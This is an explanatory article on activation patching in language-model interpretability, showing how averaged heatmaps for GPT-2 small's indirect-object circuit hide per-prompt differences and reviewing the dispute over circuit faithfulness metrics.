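# Averaged activation patching heatmaps and the differences between prompts that they hide

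## Activation patching, heatmaps and the task of naming the indirect object

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model cause a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the numbers that one part computed, inserts them into a run on a slightly different prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, as Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Results usually appear as a heatmap, a grid with one cell per model part, coloured by that part's average effect on the answer over many prompts.

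Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The model processes the text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long vector called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Every layer adds to this vector, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. The model computes the logits for the next token from the residual stream at the last position.

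Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks are the components that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight on that token's position. An MLP block is a small network of neurons that transforms the stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that much of this research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Researchers label its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

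### One patching experiment

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the right answer is the name that the second clause doesn't repeat.

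The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" in this clean prompt with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts share their grammar, setting and names, so most of what the model computes is the same for both. The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model prefers "Mary".

The experiment takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The clean run processes the clean prompt and stores the activations, meaning the outputs of the components. The corrupted run processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records its logit difference. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, except that one component gets its stored clean output; everything downstream of it then recomputes. For prompt pair i, the patching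 effect of that component is

e_i = (patched_i − corrupted_i) / (clean_i − corrupted_i)

where each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives +3.4, the corrupted run −2.6, and the patched run +1.9. Then e_i = (1.9 + 2.6) / (3.4 + 2.6) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75, and the component has restored three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means that patching changed nothing and 1 means full recovery. Nothing keeps the effect inside that range: a patched value of −3.2 would give −0.1, a component whose clean output pushes the answer away from Mary.

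The logit difference has two practical advantages over the probability of "Mary". It is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally, which play no part in choosing between the two. It also registers components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that one such head, 11.10, did not show up in the probability because the corrupted run already gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, leaving the head almost no room to lower it.

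The logit difference can also mislead, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, it rises when a patch merely damages the model and leaves it with no preference between the names. In the example above, a patched value of 0 would give an effect of 2.6 / 6.0, or about 0.43, even if the component carried no information about Mary. They advise checking the score of each answer separately.

One can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. The formula then gives the share of the gap that survives, and one minus that is the share the patch removed. Heimersheim and Nanda call inserting clean values into a corrupted run denoising, and the reverse noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose component C works only when it gets the right signal from both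 A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer. If C needs the right signal from only one of them, restoring either one helps, and corrupting either one alone does no harm. This happens in practice, for instance with backup heads that take over when another head fails. A head can therefore look important on a heatmap made in one direction and unimportant on a heatmap made in the other.

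### From one pair of prompts to a heatmap

To draw a heatmap, a researcher repeats the patched run for each component being studied. A layer-by-head map of GPT-2 small has 144 cells, one for each head's output. A layer-by-position map usually patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one token. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes such a map for a single IOI pair. In the early layers, the effect is at the repeated name in the second clause, the only token that differs between the prompts. In layers 7 and 8, it jumps to the last token without appearing at any token in between. Only the sharpness of the jump is informative, because the experiment's design guarantees where the effect starts and ends.

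Results from a single pair of prompts also depend on incidental wording. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda estimates that a built-in bias raises its logit by about 1 relative to that of "Mary", when the total logit difference is about 3. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts and averaging the two results cancels this bias. Subtracting the corrupted value in the formula above also cancels it if the bias is constant, but other effects of names and phrasing remain. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise further. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that retraces the IOI analysis, uses eight prompts, which Nanda considers too few. Zhang and Nanda average over 500.

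The number in a cell is therefore the mean effect, (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n. Suppose a head's cell shows 0.2 after 100 prompts. The head may have restored 0.2 of the gap on every prompt. It could also have restored the whole gap on 20 prompts and nothing on the other 80, or had an effect of 0.6 on 60 prompts and −0.4 on 40. All three cases produce the same colour, so the colour doesn't show whether the head has a modest effect on every prompt, has a strong effect on a few, or helps on some and hurts on others.

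The usual rules for reading a heatmap do not measure how much prompts differ. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect, but that standard deviation is taken across heads, after averaging over prompts. Some methods average even earlier. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) patches in the mean of a head's activations over several clean runs, then averages the resulting effects over corrupted prompts and datasets. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) computes importance scores separately for a single sentence pair and as an average over many variants of the task, then reports whichever gives the smaller set of components. That rule is sensible if the aim is a small set, but it leaves the disagreement between the two levels unexamined.

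There is some reason to expect results to differ between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the sets of connections that mattered in GPT-2 for two prompts from the same task, making a verb agree with its subject. The sets contained 712 and 754 connections, but only 12.6% of the connections that appeared in either set appeared in both. This comparison covers only one pair of prompts, one of them a garbled sentence, so it shows that large differences can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are.

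### The heads that name the indirect object

IOI is a good task in which to look for such differences because its mechanism is unusually well documented. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), it got only 79.7% of prompts right, presumably because the correct name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

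A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that appears twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S1 to the token after it |
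| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, and more diffusely 0.10 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and more diffusely 5.8, 5.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
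| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when the name movers are knocked out |

The evidence for these roles goes beyond patching. For example, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time. The negative name movers matter for reading heatmaps because these two heads, on average, work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

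The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information, the identity of the subject (the token signal) and the position of its first mention (the position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were inverted. Inverting the token signal reduced the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position signal had a larger effect, reducing it to −0.99, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name.

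That matters because IOI prompts come in two orders, which researchers label using A for the indirect object and B for the subject. The example above, with Mary first, is ABBA, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA. Wang and colleagues used every template in both orders, so their averages pool prompts in which the subject first appears in different positions, and the position signal must differ between them. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in an ABBA prompt, a common corruption, produces a BABA prompt, so it reverses the name order along with the answer.

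The choice of corruption also changes which heads stand out in the heatmap. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with the other name and patched one head at a time, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. When they changed S1 and the indirect object instead, they detected all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. Wang and colleagues needed a finer method, path patching, which passes a change in one head only to a chosen target while holding the other heads fixed.

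### Circuits, edges and attribution scores

The 26 heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. These connections, called edges, carry one component's output to a later component. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds that one can evaluate a circuit only together with a rule for what replaces everything outside it, whether values from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or learned constants.

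Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains after this replacement. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) computes it as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's score on the task, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. This is the patching formula applied to a whole circuit instead of one component. Wang and colleagues, who replaced outside activations with averages and used a slightly different formula, put their IOI circuit at 87%. Because that figure compares two averages, a circuit could also reach it by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. The circuit also failed their hardest test, a search for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model score differently. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

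GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching all of them takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of patching every edge on a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. An edge's attribution score is the difference between its corrupted and clean activations, multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure responds to a small change at the point where the edge arrives. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching.

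The gradient estimate is less accurate than patching because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and patching can make a large one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with actual patching results on a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. The estimate can also be too low. If the output measure is flat at the clean activation, the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge as irrelevant, even when patching it would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs (they use five). Across their six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits at least as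 faithful as those from EAP.

Either way, the score is computed for each prompt pair and then averaged. Syed and colleagues always take the mean over pairs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual method, which is to score every edge on every example, average the scores over the dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts. They point out that no step tests whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and that the method can return only one circuit even if it doesn't.

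## Reading the effect of a component on each prompt

Averaging over prompts is the last step of a patching run. By then the researcher already has one logit difference for every prompt and every patched component, and a script that goes straight to the heatmap throws these numbers away after taking their mean. The alternative is to keep them in a table with one row per prompt and one column per component. The column means of this table are the cells of the usual heatmap. In pseudocode, for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

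```
clean_ld     = logit_diff(model(clean_prompts))       # one number per prompt
corrupted_ld = logit_diff(model(corrupted_prompts))   # one number per prompt
saved        = head outputs from the clean run

for head in all_heads:
    output = model(corrupted_prompts, with this head's output set to saved[head])
    patched_ld[:, head] = logit_diff(output)          # keep the column, no mean yet

effect  = (patched_ld - corrupted_ld) / (clean_ld - corrupted_ld)   # row by row
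heatmap = mean of effect over the prompts
```

A model that runs a batch of 500 prompts returns 500 separate outputs, so a table of per-prompt effects takes no extra computation. It also takes little storage. A table of 144 heads over a thousand prompts holds 144,000 numbers, or about 0.6 megabytes, and a table of all 32,491 edges over the same prompts would take about 130 megabytes.

Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend making one large table, with a row per patching experiment and a column per metric, and drawing many plots from it. For comparing prompts, the table also needs columns that describe each prompt, such as its template, the names in it and their order. It should include the raw logit differences as well as the effects, because the effect is a ratio and becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close.

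Methods that average activations before patching preserve fewer differences between prompts. For example, *Causality ≠ Invariance* patches in mean activations, so a table of its effects would show differences between corrupted prompts but not between clean ones.

### Three heads with the same mean

In an invented example, three heads each have a mean effect of 0.30 over 100 prompts. The steady head (case A) restores 0.30 of the gap on every prompt. The selective head (case B) restores the whole gap on 30 prompts and has no effect on the other 70. The mixed head (case C) restores 0.80 of the gap on 60 prompts and has an effect of −0.45 on the other 40.

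| Statistic | Steady (A) | Selective (B) | Mixed (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Share of prompts with a positive effect | 100% | 30% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Effective number of prompts | 100 | 30 | 19 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The median differs across the three heads, but on its own it is misleading for two of them. The selective head has a median of 0, which makes it look irrelevant, although it determines the answer on 30 prompts. The mixed head has a median of 0.80, which makes it look strong and hides the harm it does on 40 prompts. The median is also unstable when effects fall into two clusters. If the selective head determined the answer on 51 prompts instead of 30, its median would jump from 0 to 1.

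The share of prompts with a positive effect is the easiest of these numbers to explain, but it works well here because the example has exact zeros, and real effects are almost never exactly zero. Suppose the selective head's 70 zeros were tiny values scattered evenly around zero. About 35 of them would count as positive, the share would rise to 65%, and the head would look much like the mixed one. A better summary counts the prompts above a threshold such as 0.1, those below −0.1, and those in between. These counts are 100, 0 and 0 for the steady head, 30, 0 and 70 for the selective head, and 60, 40 and 0 for the mixed head. The threshold is a judgement call, and the researcher should fix it before looking at the results.

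The standard deviation measures how far effects typically lie from their mean. It separates the steady head from the other two patterns, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other or from a smooth spread. Effects that followed a bell curve around 0.30 could also have a standard deviation of 0.46 without forming clumps.

The effective number of prompts is (Σe)² / Σe², the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of their squares. If a head has the same effect on k prompts and none on the rest, the formula gives k. For the selective head it gives 30² / 30 = 30. For the mixed head, the sum is 48 − 18 = 30 and the sum of squares is 38.4 + 8.1 = 46.5. The effective number is therefore 900 / 46.5, or about 19.

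The mixed head's effective number is only 19, even though the head has a sizeable effect on all 100 prompts, because positive and negative effects cancel in the numerator and add up in the denominator. Replacing each effect by its absolute value in the formula gives 66² / 46.5, or about 94. A large difference between the two versions suggests cancellation. The effective number contains no information beyond the mean and the standard deviation, because it equals n / (1 + (SD / mean)²), where n is the number of prompts and SD the standard deviation. It is useful because it expresses their ratio as a number of prompts.

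Taking absolute values before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling and raises the mixed head's score to 0.66, but it hides the direction of the effects. A head with an effect of −0.80 on 60 prompts and +0.45 on 40 harms the answer on average, yet it would also score 0.66. The mean of absolute values also doesn't separate the steady head from the selective one. A head that does nothing still gets a positive score if its measured effects scatter around zero, and adding prompts does not bring that score to zero.

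If there is room for only three numbers per head, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are probably the best choice. They are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30 for the steady head, 0, 0 and 1 for the selective head, and −0.45, 0.80 and 0.80 for the mixed head. They miss any group smaller than a tenth of the prompts. For example, all three percentiles would be 0 for a head that mattered on only five prompts out of 100.

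### Plots that separate the cases

A sorted strip plot shows one head's effect on each prompt as a dot, with the effect on the vertical axis and the dots ordered from lowest to highest. The steady head gives a flat line at 0.30. The selective head's line steps up from 0 to 1 after the 70th dot, and the mixed head's line steps up from −0.45 to 0.80 after the 40th. The plot is a good one to draw first because it needs no bins or thresholds. With real data the steps become slopes, and a long, even slope suggests that the prompts differ by degree and don't form groups.

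A histogram of the same numbers makes clumps easier to see, but its shape depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins can merge two clumps into one, and with only 100 prompts, narrow bins can split a smooth spread into several false clumps. Centring one bin on zero helps because it groups tiny positive and tiny negative effects together.

Neither plot shows whether different heads matter on the same prompts. To see this, the researcher can draw the whole table as a heatmap, with prompts as rows and heads as columns. The colour scale should be centred on zero, with one colour for positive effects and another for negative ones. If the rows stay in the order in which a script generated the prompts, the selective head's column looks like random speckle. Sorting the rows by a known property, such as template or name order, shows whether the effect follows that property. Sorting them by the effect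 of one head shows whether the effects of other heads change along with it. The researcher can also order the rows with a clustering algorithm, but an algorithm that places similar rows next to each other will produce some visible blocks even in noise.

A scatter plot compares two heads by plotting each prompt as a point whose coordinates are the two heads' effects. For example, two more invented heads might each have an effect of 1 on 50 of 100 prompts and 0 on the other 50. Both have a mean of 0.50, and their histograms are identical. If they act on the same 50 prompts, the points lie at (1, 1) and (0, 0). If they act on opposite halves, the points lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each prompt relies on one head or the other. No statistic computed on one head at a time can distinguish these cases, and the averaged heatmap shows two equal cells in both. Points along the line between (1, 0) and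 (0, 1) are only a reason to look further, since two heads could do the same job on different prompts.

Drawing a scatter plot for every pair of the 144 heads would take 10,296 plots, so in practice a researcher would draw them only for heads whose effects have a large mean or a large spread across prompts. Choosing by the mean alone would leave out heads whose positive and negative effects cancel.

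### What the mean still answers

The mean is the effect to expect on a prompt drawn at random from the set. Adding up each head's effects is also the correct way to find the head whose clean output restores the most of the gap over the whole set, whether those effects come from a few prompts or from all of them.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results don't show how the model behaves outside the distribution of prompts used. This limitation is mild for the steady head, whose mean would stay at 0.30 under a different mixture of the same prompts. The selective head's mean would be 0.60 if 60% of the prompts were of the kind it responds to, and 0 if none were, with no change in the model. The post *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of them probably so rare that they don't matter on the vast majority of inputs. If that picture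 is right, a component in a rare circuit will have a mean close to zero on any broad set of prompts, however strong its effect is on the few where it acts.

A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × SD / √n. For the selective head it is 0.30 ± 0.09, or 0.21 to 0.39, and none of the 100 prompts has an effect in that range. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to 0.30 ± 0.009 while the standard deviation stayed at 0.46. More prompts make the estimate of the mean more precise without bringing the individual effects any closer to it, so a heatmap with tight error bars can still include a head that has little or no effect on most prompts.

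### How much effects vary in the indirect object circuit

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much patching effects vary between prompts. They generated 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts for GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean partner but had three new, distinct names, so it had no indirect object to identify. They then patched all 144 heads one at a time in both directions. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

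The table gives a mean and a confidence interval for each of six heads. The values are in units of logit difference and are not divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Because the paper describes how it computed the intervals, readers can recover the standard deviations by multiplying each half-width by √1000 / 1.96, or about 16.

| Head | Class | Denoising mean | Denoising SD | Noising mean | Noising SD |
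|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 | 1.18 | +0.29 | 0.60 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.82 | 1.05 | +0.38 | 0.60 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | +0.31 | 0.65 | +0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 1.03 | −1.25 | 0.92 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 0.32 | +1.21 | 0.97 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | 0.26 | +1.08 | 0.55 |

In 22 of the 26 heads, the effect varies across prompts by more than its denoising mean, but 10 of these have a mean of 0.03 or less in absolute value, which nearly any spread would exceed. Of the other 16 heads, 12 still vary by more than their mean. The four that don't are the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the two negative name movers, which all write directly to the output and have large effects. Head 9.9 has an effective number of about 830 prompts out of 1,000, compared with about 190 for the backup head 10.6.

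Head 8.6's denoising mean is so close to zero that its cell on a heatmap would be blank, yet its effect on a pair typically differs from that mean by about a third of a logit. The head almost certainly helped on some pairs and hurt on others, and these effects nearly cancelled in the average. If no effect were positive, at least one pair would need an effect of nearly −5, because the average squared effect can't exceed the average effect size times the largest effect size. That is larger than the model's whole mean logit difference on this task, which is 3.56.

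The direction of patching also matters. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have almost no average effect in denoising but some of the largest in noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that these heads contribute only when other heads are active too, and the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name for 5.5 to detect. The same conversion shows that about 15 of the 26 heads vary by more than their mean in noising, compared with 22 in denoising. A per-prompt table should therefore have separate columns for the two directions. The researcher can then subtract the denoising effect from the noising effect on each prompt to get what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the interaction, which measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. They propose using its size and sign to flag conclusions that depend on the prompt. But averaging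 the interaction can also hide differences between prompts. The average for 9.9 is −2.28, which could come from similar interactions on every pair or from very different ones.

They also report one result pair by pair. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit. The same ordering held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is common but has a fair number of exceptions. The averages alone could not show this, because a minority of pairs with a huge difference could have produced them.

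For single heads, the paper gives means and intervals but not the 1,000 individual effects. The standard deviation of 0.65 for head 10.6 could come from a few dozen prompts with large effects, two opposed groups, or a smooth spread. Some of this variation may come from the corrupted prompts, because each pair received its own random set of new names. The effects vary a great deal, but we can't tell from these statistics whether the prompts fall into distinct kinds.

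### Where single facts peak

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) plotted a distribution over prompts for a different task. They studied 652 facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, restored the clean outputs of the MLP blocks in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Repeating this across the model gave a separate curve for each fact, which peaked at the layers where restoring the outputs recovered the most probability.

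Earlier work had averaged such curves, found the largest effects in the early layers, and therefore chose layer 6 as the default layer for editing facts in GPT-J. The peaks for individual facts were spread much more widely than the average suggested. For many facts, the peak fell outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the editing methods target, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

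The location of a peak is a rough measure, though. Hase and colleagues show that it shifts with the number of layers restored at once. With a window of ten, the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, which favours layer 5. With smaller windows, the peaks move towards the first and last layers. Most curves were also broad, so a small difference can decide which layer counts as the peak. Only 74 of the 652 facts had a concentrated effect, meaning that no more than three layers besides the peak reached half its height.

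Hase and colleagues also used the individual facts to test the reasoning behind the default. If a fact's peak marks where the model stores it, editing there should work best. The earlier work had checked this by comparing the average tracing curve with the average success of edits at each layer, but Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The editing method's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, some with much more variable success, tracing never added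 more than 3.2 percentage points.

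## Spread between prompts that the measurement creates

A head's measured effect can vary between prompts even when the head does the same job on all of them. Four features of a patching experiment can cause this: a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs, the choice of corrupted prompt, later components that compensate for the patched one, and the direction of patching. A researcher should check each of these before concluding that the model handles some prompts differently.

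### Small gaps and the order of averaging

The patching effect is the amount a patch restores divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. Suppose the gap is 4.0 on one prompt and the patch restores 2.0, while on another the gap is 0.1 and the patch restores 0.3. The effects are 0.5 and 3.0, and their mean is 1.75, so the heatmap cell would show the head restoring 175% of the gap. Dividing the total restored by the total gap instead gives (2.0 + 0.3) / (4.0 + 0.1), or 0.56.

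The second figure is also an average of the two effects, but it weights each prompt by its gap, so the first prompt gets 98% of the weight. The mean of ratios gives the average share restored per prompt, and the ratio of means gives the share of the total gap restored. Both are legitimate, but the mean of ratios is unstable when a gap is small. An incidental change of 0.3 in the logit difference, perhaps from an unusual name, changes the first prompt's effect by 0.075 and the second's by 3. If the second gap were −0.1, the same restored amount would give an effect of −3.0, so a helpful head would look harmful.

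To check whether small gaps cause the spread, the researcher can plot each prompt's effect against its gap. If they do, the points form a funnel, wide where the gap is small and narrow where it is large. The researcher can also plot the restored amount in logits against the gap, which involves no division. If a head always restores the same share, the points fall along a straight line through the origin, with that share as the slope.

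One remedy is to exclude prompts whose gap falls below some minimum, such as 1 logit. The researcher should choose the minimum before looking at the results and report how many prompts it removes. Excluding prompts changes the question, though, because it leaves out those whose clean and corrupted versions the model barely distinguishes, and these may include the inputs on which a circuit fails.

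### A dispute over the indirect object circuit

Faithfulness involves the same kind of division. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. For each prompt, they computed the share of the full model's logit difference that remained.

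The interquartile range of the scores, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to about 50 percentage points wide, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A score of 20,000% means that the circuit's logit difference was 200 times the full model's, for example 3 against 0.015. Division by a tiny number almost certainly explains these outliers. It explains the interquartile range less well, because that range excludes extreme scores.

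The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which gave their 87%. Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score. The score was consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that an ideal circuit should have similar faithfulness across the inputs of a task. If it doesn't, the circuit is at least partly optimised to balance scores far above 100% against scores below 0%. On this reading, the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

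They also found a wide spread for a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. They measured the probability of the right answer without dividing by the full model's score, so small denominators can't be the cause. But probability can also distort the effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability.

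### The reply: extreme scores and small total effects

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation is largely harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1, so 0 is a perfect match. Their argument depends on the score's denominator, the total effect, which is how far the full model's output measure moves when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one.

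Researchers usually average edge scores over many prompts to find one circuit, which might suit some prompts better than others. To test whether this explains the spread, Wu and colleagues first found a separate circuit for each prompt, with the same target of 826 edges each time. They used GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", which call for a plural verb. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached about 20. Averaging scores over prompts therefore can't be the main cause of the spread.

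The measure is also erratic on a single prompt. Sample 78's circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with only 31 edges but around 80 with more edges, even though a larger circuit should resemble the full model more closely. Wu and colleagues explain that a single prompt tests a circuit at only one point, where a poor circuit can match the model by coincidence. To reduce this noise, they also use a pessimistic version, which takes the worst unfaithfulness among all circuits of the given size or larger.

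They then compared each prompt's unfaithfulness score with its total effect. Prompts with small total effects tended to have the highest scores. But the undivided error, the distance between the circuit's output and the model's, tended to be larger on prompts with large total effects. So the circuit was usually not furthest from the model on the prompts with the worst scores.

Changing the first noun from singular to plural barely affected the model's choice of verb on sample 78. The output measure for this task is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, which lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's output and the model's can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 means that this difference was 80 times the total effect, so the total effect was at most 2 / 80 = 0.025.

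This doesn't explain why a circuit with a fixed number of edges does proportionally worse when the total effect is small, since its error could shrink by the same factor. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse performance to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the total effect is larger on one prompt than on another, most of the increase comes from the few most important edges, and the many minor edges contribute only slightly more.

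Suppose that on a strong prompt the top edges contribute 0.90 to the output and the rest contribute 0.10, while on a weak prompt they contribute 0.05 and 0.08. A circuit containing only the top edges misses 10% of the total effect on the strong prompt and 62% on the weak one, although the amounts it misses, 0.10 and 0.08, are almost the same. If heads behave the same way, dividing by the gap will make minor heads look more important on weak prompts.

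Wu and colleagues checked these trends on GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M, for three tasks and many circuit sizes. The trends generally held, but many of the correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers explain that some templates easily reach low unfaithfulness on every prompt, which leaves little variation to correlate. In a task that involved predicting a later year, the undivided error first rose with the total effect and then fell, so for that comparison they removed the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range.

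They also defend the order of averaging that Wang and colleagues used. Edge scoring already sums over prompts, so a faithfulness score that sums before dividing measures the behaviour that the edge scores account for. Summing first also gives less weight to errors on prompts with small total effects.

The reply makes a good case that a score of several thousand percent is weak evidence against a circuit, and that researchers shouldn't rank prompts by these ratios. It doesn't settle whether ordinary variation is harmless. The correlations show the direction of a trend, but not how much of an interquartile range of 50 points it explains. The circuits also came from an automated method, so they are not the 26 heads that Miller and colleagues tested. Recomputing the interquartile range for those heads using only prompts with a large logit difference would be a more direct test. The reply also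 mostly compares prompts within one template. The same paper finds that different templates use different circuits, so a circuit built from several templates may fail on some prompts for reasons unrelated to division.

Summing before dividing can also hide the problem that worried Miller and colleagues, where errors on different prompts cancel out. Suppose the total effect is 4 logits on each of two prompts, and the circuit produces 7 on one and 1 on the other. Both sums are 8, so faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit is wrong by 3 logits on each prompt. Adding the absolute errors and dividing by the summed total effects gives 6 / 8 = 0.75. This ratio counts the errors that cancel out in the sums, and it doesn't become huge when one prompt has a tiny total effect.

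### The choice of corrupted prompt

The patching effect on a clean prompt also depends on the corrupted prompt it is paired with. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt that begins with "John and Mary" and repeats "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" picks out components that track both the indirect object's name and its position. Swapping the two names throughout leaves the indirect object in second place, so it picks out components that track the name but not its position. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" picks out components that respond to whether a name is repeated.

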